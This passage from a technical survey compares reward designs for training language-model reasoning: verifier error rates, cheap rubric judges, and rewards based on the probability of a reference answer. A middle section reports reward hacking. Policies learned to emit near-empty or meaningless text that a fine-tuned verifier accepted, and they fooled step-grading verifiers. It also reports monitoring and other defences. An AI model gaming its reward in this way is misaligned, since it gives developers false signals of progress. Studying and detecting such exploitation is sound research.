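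In one set of runs, they flipped either all the results for a group of rollouts or none. When each group had a 20% chance of being flipped, the policy scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached without errors. It lost 2.0 points at 30%, and its score dropped substantially at 40%. Results vary from run to run, so the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with a flip probability of q, the advantages shrink on average to 1 − 2q times their true size. This factor equals J, because both error rates are q.

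Errors in individual rollouts did more damage. The table gives the best score in training with a 10% chance of each kind of flip.

| What flips together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 90.0% |
| Every result in the group | 89.1% |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3% |
| One rollout's results on all its tests | 86.4% |
| Single results | 85.4% |

J is 0.8 in all four rows with errors, so it can't explain the differences between them. One possible reason shows up in a group where all eight rollouts fail. If the verifier wrongly passes all eight, the policy still learns nothing. If it wrongly passes only one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. When each rollout has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly passed, some but not all of them pass in 57% of such groups. The last two rows are probably the better guide to a generative verifier, because it judges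 each rollout separately.

Even in these rows, the errors are less harmful than a real verifier's, because Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up. Such errors partly cancel out over several passes through the data, whereas a real verifier that doesn't recognise "4.9 N·m" will reject it every time.

They also replaced the tests with language models that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy scored 48.7% before training. Its best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, which are about 93% and 53% of the improvement from training with real tests. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the two may differ in more than accuracy. The smaller one may not have saved compute. The only Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters uses about 3 billion of them per token, so if that was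 the larger verifier, it used less compute per token than the smaller one.

### Where the formula stops holding

The formula assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the rollout is correct. It also leaves out the policy, which can matter just as much. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% with none flipped. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

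Some policies have improved even when the verifier's J was 0. In another group's experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, researchers may be overestimating how much error a typical policy can tolerate.

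The formula also doesn't account for mistakes in the references. If a reference is wrong, even a perfect verifier will reject every correct rollout for that question. When researchers replaced 10% of the references with the policy's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and when they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points. Paying for a better verifier doesn't help, and rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

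Error rates also change during training. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger, because stronger policies solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On the hardest of four mathematics sets, one checker accepted only 78% of correct answers. On the web questions from *General-Reasoner*, Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct answers.

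In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on competition problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with Math-Verify as the only verifier. When a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model also rechecked Math-Verify's rejections, the score reached 57.3%. The more accurate verifier increased training time by 25.7%, but it was worthwhile in this case because training for longer with Math-Verify alone didn't close the 2.3-point gap.

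### What a fixed test can predict

Developers usually choose a verifier by testing it on responses that people have already graded. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is one such test. It has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response. The responses come from 22 language models, and at least two people graded each one. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two.

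The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The third column shows what happens when the verifier doesn't see the reference.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | Without the reference | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9 | – | 87.9 |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 94.0 | – | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8 | 80.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4 | 77.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
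| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | – | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 55.4 | 33.9 |

Giving a verifier a reference answer can improve its accuracy more than using a much larger model. Qwen3-4B with the reference was right more often than Qwen3-235B without it. Training on suitable verdicts also helps. Su and colleagues' small verifier scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which supplied its training labels.

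In the harder set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, about the same as Qwen3-4B. Math-Verify does relatively well there, probably because it rejects so many answers.

Yan and colleagues then used five of the verifiers to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. The policy clearly improved when the verifier was Qwen3-4B or GPT-OSS-20B. According to Gupta and Joshi, language-model verifiers with at least 92% accuracy improved the policy, while those with 81% or less left it worse than before training. No verifier in this experiment had an accuracy between these figures, so the threshold could be anywhere between them, and it may differ for other policies or kinds of question.

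Half of VerifyBench's answers are correct, so J equals 2 × accuracy − 1, and the verifier with 81.1% accuracy has a J of 0.62. Random flips of whole groups at a J of 0.6 lowered the Python policy's score by less than a point, yet this verifier made its policy worse. Real mistakes must therefore affect training differently from random ones.

A verifier that is much more accurate on a fixed test can also be only slightly better as a reward in training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a family of verifiers on about 43,000 graded answers. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 96.9% of a test set, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o without written reasoning and 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that, as a reward, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. Much of xVerify's lead on the test comes from multiple-choice and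 classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On mathematics questions, the small xVerify model was right on 94.6% and Math-Verify on 86.7%.

The main weakness of any fixed test is that other models wrote the answers before training began. During training, the policy's answers shift towards whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 has a feature that makes the verifier wrongly accept it. In a test with 2,000 answers, this would lower the verifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, too little to notice. A training step with 1,024 rollouts would contain about one such rollout, and rewarding it would make the feature more common.

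### Errors that the policy can exploit

Huang and colleagues saw this when they tried to improve their small verifier. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts and tested it on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. It recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

In training, the improved verifier worked for about 450 iterations. Then its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which checked a sample of the same rollouts, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy had learned to submit answers that were almost empty or long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted them. The best version of the policy from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% with rules alone. In a similar run on science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

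Math-Verify's rules checked every answer first and would reject an empty one, but they gave no protection because the model can reverse every rejection, as in TinyV.

Results with the *General-Reasoner* verifier are mixed. Huang and colleagues used it to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and saw no exploitation in three sets of training data, including the web questions it was built for. But when Meta used it alone on problems with matrices and piecewise functions, the policy ended up worse than before training. A verifier's reliability seems to depend on the questions and on which outputs the policy happens to produce.

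Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments on exploitation in which Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the feature at the start and how much extra reward the feature brought. With one feature, the policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With another, it got stuck at 64.3%. When a feature worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

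Whether training with a given verifier fails also depends partly on chance. In another experiment from the survey, a policy was trained on mathematics with a language model's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A developer who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

Verifiers that grade each step of a solution can also be fooled. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained with such verifiers earned almost perfect grades while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. These verifiers work without a reference, which probably makes them easier to fool.

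Some false positives are harmless because the policy cannot learn to exploit them. The tests that come with one popular set of Python problems accept 15.3% of the programs that stricter tests reject. One study found that training with these weak tests inflated the reward by more than 8 points but barely changed the policy's accuracy on other problems.

### Defences

Larger verifiers don't reliably resist misleading answers. Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of misleading answer, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the answers on average. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the same model accepted 66.8%. The two studies used different misleading answers, and probably different prompts, so a low rate in one test is weak evidence that a verifier will do well in another.

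The xVerify models accepted fewer misleading answers. They output only a label, so they produce no reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of each main type of misleading answer. Huang and colleagues also used it in training, as a second check after Math-Verify. The rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy finished at 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the policy trained with rules alone. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of verifier. But xVerify was trained on different data from the verifier that failed, so its resistance to misleading answers may come from the data rather than the lack of reasoning.

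Researchers can also fine-tune a verifier to reject the misleading answers they have found. In one experiment in the survey, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned verifier between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some of the updates. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step delayed training that would otherwise have stalled permanently. Preventing a collapse required using the trusted verifier every second step, which would give up half the savings from a cheap verifier.

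Monitoring costs far less. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the gap between GPT-4o's verdicts and the verifier's revealed the exploitation. *xVerify* reports a price of $20.15 for 6,122 GPT-4o verdicts with reasoning, so one such check would cost about $3. Monitoring can't prevent exploitation, but it lets a developer stop the run and return to an earlier version of the policy.

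### Cheap judges for written criteria

The most encouraging evidence for cheap verifiers comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a later study by Plesner and colleagues. They used more than 11,000 H100-hours to train Qwen3 policies to answer medical, legal and financial questions. The rewards came from judges that applied a rubric of weighted criteria written for each question. The team screened 52 models and chose 12 as judges for training. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the finished policies.

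The table shows results for eight of the judges on the hard medical questions. Agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts that matched those of an expensive model, averaged over the three expensive models. The last two columns give the trained policies' scores, where 1 is a perfect response.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
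| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with the expensive models is at best a rough guide to how well it will work as a reward. LFM2 24B had low agreement and, as expected, made the smallest policy worse. But Qwen3 8B ruined both policies in the table even though it agreed with the expensive models far more often than Qwen3 Next 80B did. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain why.

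Using Gemma 4 26B throughout cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8% compared with the expensive models, and the resulting policies scored an average of 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement cut the estimated cost by 99.7% but widened the average gap to 2.7 points. The gap can be larger in a single field. On the full range of medical questions, the policy trained with the cheapest judge that met the 80% threshold scored 6.2 points below the one trained with the best judge and achieved only 46% of the possible improvement.

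At the study's prices, grading the 96,000 rollouts in a full medical run would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Running Gemma on one's own hardware would take about 14 H100-hours, at 0.51 H100-seconds per rollout. Most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token, since Claude used only 3.9 times as many tokens. Claude used more partly because it judged one criterion per call, while Gemma judged up to three.

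Plesner and colleagues never trained policies with the most expensive judges, because grading would have cost too much, so the study doesn't show that cheap judges train policies as well as expensive ones do. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it did, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse. They ran no controlled repeats, and differences of a point or two could be luck.

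Rubrics may also tolerate more verifier errors than a single match-or-mismatch comparison with a reference, where one error makes the whole reward wrong. The questions have between 11 and 18 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict usually changes only a small part of the reward, and random mistakes on different criteria partly cancel out.

These results are easier to reconcile with the failures of weak verifiers if we separate price from ability. Gemma 4 26B agreed with the expensive models about as often as Grok 4.20 did, although Grok cost ten times as much in the screening test. The expensive models agreed with each other on only 84% to 91% of criteria, which left limited room for any judge to do better. Qwen3 8B cost more than Gemma 4 26B in the screening test, yet it ruined training. Developers can often save money by switching to a cheaper model of similar ability, but accepting much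 worse verdicts to save money is riskier.

A short trial run with each candidate would reveal failures that agreement scores miss, like that of Qwen3 8B, but it might not reveal exploitation. The medical runs lasted about 100 steps, and Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitable errors. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier seemed fine until the policy trained with it had produced at least nine times as many rollouts as one of the medical runs.

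## Can the model's own probability of the reference replace the verifier?

A verifier judges the answer that the policy wrote. A training system can do without one by keeping the policy's chain of thought, replacing the policy's answer with the reference, and computing the probability that the policy gives to the reference tokens. Good reasoning should make the reference more probable, so this probability can serve as the reward. This reference-probability reward needs no second model or written verdict.

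### From verdicts to probabilities

The simplest version is VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive from the ordinary binary reward. Suppose "4.9 J" is the only string that counts as right, and after a certain chain of thought the policy would write it 60% of the time. The binary reward is then 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. That average is the policy's probability of the reference:

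average binary reward after the reasoning = P(reference | question, reasoning)

The system can compute the right-hand side directly, so the policy doesn't have to write an answer. A policy that maximises this reward also maximises its share of exact matches.

Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the average reward fastest:

gradient = average of R × [∇ log P(reasoning | question) + ∇ log P(reference | question, reasoning)]

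R is the reward, and ∇ means "the gradient of". The first term makes a chain of thought more probable in proportion to its reward, as in other reinforcement learning. The second is supervised training on the reference, weighted by the same reward, so the policy trains most heavily on the reference when its reasoning already made the reference probable. In the first term, VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question from R. Without this subtraction, the trained policy's accuracy was more than 3% lower.

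This gradient has the same average as the one from binary rewards but less noise. In the example, the binary reward for the same reasoning varies between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.49, while VeriFree always gives 0.6. Statisticians call replacing a random quantity with an average they can calculate Rao-Blackwellization. The gradient is still noisy because the policy's chain of thought varies between samples.

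Joining the reasoning to the reference takes some care, because a single token can span the join. VeriFree's policy puts its answer after a tag in angle brackets, and depending on the answer, the tag's closing bracket can merge with the next character into one token. When the reference replaces the policy's answer, the policy might therefore train on different tokens from the ones it sampled. Zhou, Liu and colleagues avoid this by cutting just before the closing bracket, because no token in standard vocabularies spans that point. Training became unstable when they cut after the bracket instead.

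### VeriFree against a trained verifier

Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 of Ma and colleagues' web questions, keeping only those with references of fewer than seven tokens. They trained a second copy of each model with the 1.5-billion-parameter *General-Reasoner* verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
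|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7 billion, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier at the smallest model size and slightly better at the larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model also learned in fewer steps with VeriFree. The verifier runs kept Ma and colleagues' length penalty, which can halve the reward for a correct answer, so the verdicts may not account for all of the difference. A stronger verifier might also have done better, as GPT-OSS-120B did on Meta's problems with matrices and piecewise functions.

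### Longer references

The limit of seven tokens matters because the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the policy gives every token of the reference a probability of 0.9. A reference of 5 tokens then has a probability of 0.59, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If better reasoning raised every token's probability to 0.91, the long reference would be nine times as probable, but the reward would still be practically zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle enlarge such a difference, but VeriFree doesn't do this, and the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator may be larger than the rewards.

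Other methods combine the same token probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, in different ways:

| Reward | Formula | 5 tokens at 0.9 | 200 tokens at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.59 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mean probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −0.53 | −21 |
| Mean log-probability | log-probability ÷ n | −0.105 | −0.105 |

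*RLPR* averages the reference's token probabilities instead of multiplying them because a single improbable token can dominate a product. If a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. When the researchers used the product instead, the policy's accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

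RLPR also computes the mean probability of the reference with no reasoning, subtracts it from the reward, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every reward in a group changes nothing, so the benefit must come from the clipping, which gives zero reward to any reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it is with no reasoning. Leaving out this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. Another 2.9 points came from a filter that drops questions whose rewards barely vary, much as DAPO drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

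The log-probability has a different justification. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the policy's overall chance of writing the reference, averaged over every chain of thought it might produce. They want to maximise the logarithm of that average, but they can't estimate its gradient without bias from samples. The average of the logarithms is easier to handle, and by Jensen's inequality it is never larger:

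log(average of P) ≥ average of (log P)

If half of the policy's chains of thought give the reference a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the log of the average probability is log 0.5, or −0.69, while the average log-probability is −1.20. Maximising the average log-probability amounts to using the log-probability as the reward. JEPO, which Tang and colleagues propose, narrows the gap between the two quantities by averaging the probabilities over a group of rollouts before taking the logarithm. It then rewards each rollout for how much it raises the group's result, so it penalises a failed rollout less if another in the group succeeds.

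Both log-based methods also train the policy on the reference at full weight, however bad the reasoning was. Zhou, Liu and colleagues warn that if a chain of thought ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the right answer is 6, the policy learns to write 6 after reasoning its way to 7. VeriFree weights this training by the probability of 6 after such reasoning, which is low, so it has almost no effect.

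*NOVER* (2025) turns the probabilities into ranks. It starts from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and adjusts it for the length of the reasoning:

reasoning perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability ÷ N), where N = 1 + log(reasoning length)

The rollout with the lowest value ranks first. For questions with a definite answer, only that rollout gets a reward. For open-ended tasks, the rewards for eight rollouts fall with rank from 1 to 1/8, in steps of 1/8. Ranking keeps the rewards in a sensible range whatever the length of the reference, but it discards the size of the differences, so eight equally bad rollouts produce the same advantages as eight very different ones. The factor N favours longer reasoning when the probabilities are equal. A separate efficiency reward counters this by giving a rollout credit for each other rollout that has both a higher perplexity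 and longer reasoning.

*NOVER* removed references that were only a number, a word or a single sentence from three collections of reasoning questions, so it tested much longer answers than Zhou, Liu and colleagues did. Across these and four other sets covering stories, social reasoning and translation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with *NOVER*'s method averaged 47.3%. Fine-tuning on the same references reached 38.9%, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version reached 46.4%. Alibaba's version was much better at stories, scoring 67.7% against 50.8% for the model trained with *NOVER*'s method.

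### Right answers in other words

VeriFree's derivation assumes that only one string is right. For the friction question, a generative verifier can accept both "4.9 J" and "4.9 N·m", but a reference-probability reward has only "4.9 J" to go on. Suppose that string has four tokens and three chains of thought lead to three different answers. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Answer the reasoning leads to | Probabilities of "4", ".", "9", "J" | Product | Mean | Log-probability |
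|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 J | 0.95, 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.2 |
| 4.9 N·m | 0.95, 0.99, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.74 | −3.1 |
| 9.8 J (wrong) | 0.02, 0.99, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.50 | −6.3 |

With the product as the reward, the correct answer in newton-metres scores almost as low as the wrong one, and training discourages both. With the mean or the log-probability, the correct answer scores near the middle of the group, so training hardly changes how often the policy reasons this way.

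The damage may be limited for short answers, because training also teaches the policy to use the reference's wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by collecting several equivalent forms of each answer. Training with all of them produced only a slightly better policy than training with one. However, mathematical answers have few equivalent forms, while a paragraph of advice has too many to collect.

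In a long reference, the mean gives too little weight to individual words that determine the meaning. One word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a 200-token answer but contributes only 1/200 of the reward. A policy can get nearly the full mean by making the predictable words likely, since it predicts each word given all the earlier words of the reference.

*RLPR* tested how well these rewards separate right responses from wrong ones. People marked eight sampled responses to each question, and the test kept 50 web questions and 50 mathematics questions that had both right and wrong responses. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a right response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so random rewards would score about 0.5.

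| Reward | Web questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| *General-Reasoner* verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability of the reference | about 0.90 | at least 0.94 |

*RLPR* reports the results in the last row as leads of at least 20% and 2% over the verifier, which are shown in the table as percentage points. If the leads are relative, the figure for web questions could be as low as 0.83, still well ahead of the verifier. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave better rewards than the verifier.

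ROC-AUC favours graded scores, because a binary reward produces a tie whenever two responses get the same verdict. The ROC-AUC of a binary reward is roughly (1 + J) ÷ 2, so 0.69 corresponds to a J of about 0.4. That J is poor for a verifier with access to a reference, and a stronger verifier would narrow the gap. The test also used a fixed set of responses from another model, so it doesn't show what happens once a policy starts to optimise the reward.

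The advantage was much smaller in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven tests, compared with 52.0% for *General-Reasoner* and 52.6% for a policy trained with rule-based rewards on the same questions. RLPR's lead over rule-based rewards was larger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, at 3.8 points.

VeriFree scored only 49.4% in these tests, using its own code and prompt. On a smaller model, its score dropped by 8.0 points at step 400 with that prompt, while RLPR's results stayed steady across three prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found VeriFree slightly better than the *General-Reasoner* verifier on other models, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the set-up.

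### Meta's comparison

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta (2026) made the broadest comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers. Alpaca (instructions with mostly long responses) and NuminaProof (theorems with proofs) have about 50,000 examples each.

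For the short answers, the table gives the share of problems the policy solves when it always chooses its most probable next token. Meta did not include a generative verifier.

| Data and model | Before | Binary reward | Probability | Mean probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| MATH, Qwen | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
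| DeepScaleR, Llama | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepScaleR, Qwen | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |

All the reinforcement learning rewards did about equally well, and far better than fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning. Each result averages only two runs, and in the last row the two runs with the binary reward differed from each other by more than the rewards did.

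The choice of reward affects accuracy more when the policy samples its words at random according to their probabilities. With this sampling, the Qwen policy solved 55.4% of MATH problems with the binary reward and 53.3% with VeriFree's probability, but only 44.2% with the log-probability. The log-probability penalizes confident mistakes severely, because lowering the reference's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the reward as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%. The policy therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. With the plain probability, a drop from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the reward, so the policy learns to concentrate its probability on one answer.

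Tang and colleagues found the plain log-probability weaker than JEPO. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between the two when they always took the most probable token, and they judged JEPO's extra complexity unjustified. They believe the earlier tests used random sampling, which may explain the disagreement.

For long answers, Meta used perplexity to measure how well each policy predicted the references. A perplexity of 3 means the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The last two columns give the length of the chain of thought in tokens, including about five formatting tokens.

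| Data and model | Perplexity before | Probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning | Reasoning before | Reasoning after log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, Llama | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Proofs, Qwen | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

Using the plain probability as the reward did not improve the policies on proofs and made one of them worse on Alpaca. This is expected, because the probability of a long reference is a product of many per-token probabilities and so is close to zero. Using the log-probability matched ordinary fine-tuning almost exactly, and the mean probability and JEPO came within 0.03 of it.

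The match is so close because the policies had almost stopped reasoning, as the last column shows. This left only the part of the gradient that trains on the reference, so the method became ordinary fine-tuning that also uses compute to sample rollouts. With short answers, the chain of thought also shrank early in training but then recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found part of the cause. Before training, longer chains of thought went with lower log-probabilities of the reference, so the reward favoured short ones from the start. Penalties for short reasoning and for drifting from the original model each kept the chains of thought long, but made the results worse. The researchers also taught the model to write long answers after a chain of thought before starting reinforcement learning. The model then kept reasoning, but still only matched fine-tuning.

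They offer two possible explanations. A longer chain of thought makes it harder to tell which tokens helped, so useful long reasoning may take much more training to appear. Alternatively, a model may do the necessary computation inside the network as it writes a long answer, so that separate reasoning adds little.

Tang and colleagues report a better result for JEPO, which predicted proofs better than fine-tuning did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that Tang's group trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and they accept that JEPO may work on long answers given far more compute.

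For long answers, Meta measured only how well the policies predict the references and didn't grade what the policies wrote. *NOVER* scored the policy's own output and found that training on longer references beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. The *NOVER* reward also has no term that trains directly on the reference, so the policy can't improve by copying the reference instead of reasoning.

### Thoughts about the next token

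*RLP*, a method from the chip company Nvidia, applies the log-probability to ordinary documents. The model writes a thought before predicting a token, and the reward is

reward = log P(real next token | text, thought) − log P(real next token | text)

A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log 2.5, or 0.92, and a thought that lowers it earns a negative reward. The probability without the thought, 0.2 here, comes from a copy of the model that trails slightly behind it. If the copy never changed, the comparison would become outdated, and if it always matched the current model, the difference would shrink towards zero. *RLP* trains only on the thought's tokens, so it has no supervised term either.

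The log-probability reward avoids the bias towards the most common continuation that match verdicts and the plain probability share. In the earlier example, 60% of authors continue with the boiling point and 40% with Everest. The log-probability averages −0.67 if the model predicts that split and −1.85 if it gives the two continuations 99% and 1%.

The Nvidia researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents totaling 170 million tokens. Its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation covered 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%. RLPT lacks such an equal-compute baseline. The researchers also compared *RLP* with Dong and colleagues' byte-matching reward at equal computation, and *RLP* scored higher, 42.9% to 35.7%.

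Part of the improvement fades with later training. In a longer run, *RLP* put the same model 5.2 points ahead of ordinary training, but the lead fell to 2.6 points after both versions went through fine-tuning and RLVR. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. On science questions, that model finished 2 points behind the version without *RLP* when scores were averaged over four sampled answers per question.

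*RLP* needs no verdicts, but it still takes a lot of compute. To predict a single token of text, the chosen settings use 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to 32,768 generated tokens. Limiting thoughts to 64 tokens cut the average score to 11.5%, far below the untrained model's. Training on every token of a 1,000-token article could take about 33 million generated tokens, so the researchers used one random token per document.

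Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use a whole chapter as the reference. The policy reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model scores the real next chapter with and without the plan:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100%

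A perplexity improvement of 2% or more earns a reward of 1, one between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, one between 0.05% and 1% earns 0.5, and anything less earns 0. Even small improvements matter over a long text. A 2% fall in perplexity over a 2,000-token chapter raises its log-probability by about 40, making the chapter about 10¹⁷ times as probable. The reasoning may have persisted here, but not in Meta's experiments, because an empty plan earns nothing and the frozen model can't learn to predict the chapter without a plan.

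The training data was 1,004 chapters from 22 recent novels. Professional writers then compared new chapters that the frozen model wrote with different plans or with none. From their choices, Gurung and Lapata estimate a 76.5% chance that a reader would prefer a chapter written with a trained planner's plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance that a reader would prefer it to one written with an untrained planner's plan. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgments. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to anything the models wrote.

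The reward is modestly linked to quality. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a 0.33 correlation with the readers' preferences. A reward based on the real chapter also shares a limit with RLPT's match verdicts, since a good plan for a different chapter may not help predict the one the author wrote.

### Credit for single tokens

All these rewards give a single score to the whole chain of thought. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also uses the model's probabilities to divide the credit among tokens. Piao and Park add the right answer to the policy's prompt and compute the log-probability that the policy then gives each token of its earlier reasoning. They subtract the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same token without the answer in its prompt. They then raise the rollout's advantage by up to 10% for tokens that the answer makes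 more likely and lower it by up to 10% for tokens that it makes less likely.

The experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also includes a controlled test of the simpler reward, because the binary and log-probability runs used the same data and settings.

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Binary | 31.5 | 34.6 |
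| Log-probability | 31.5 | 36.4 |
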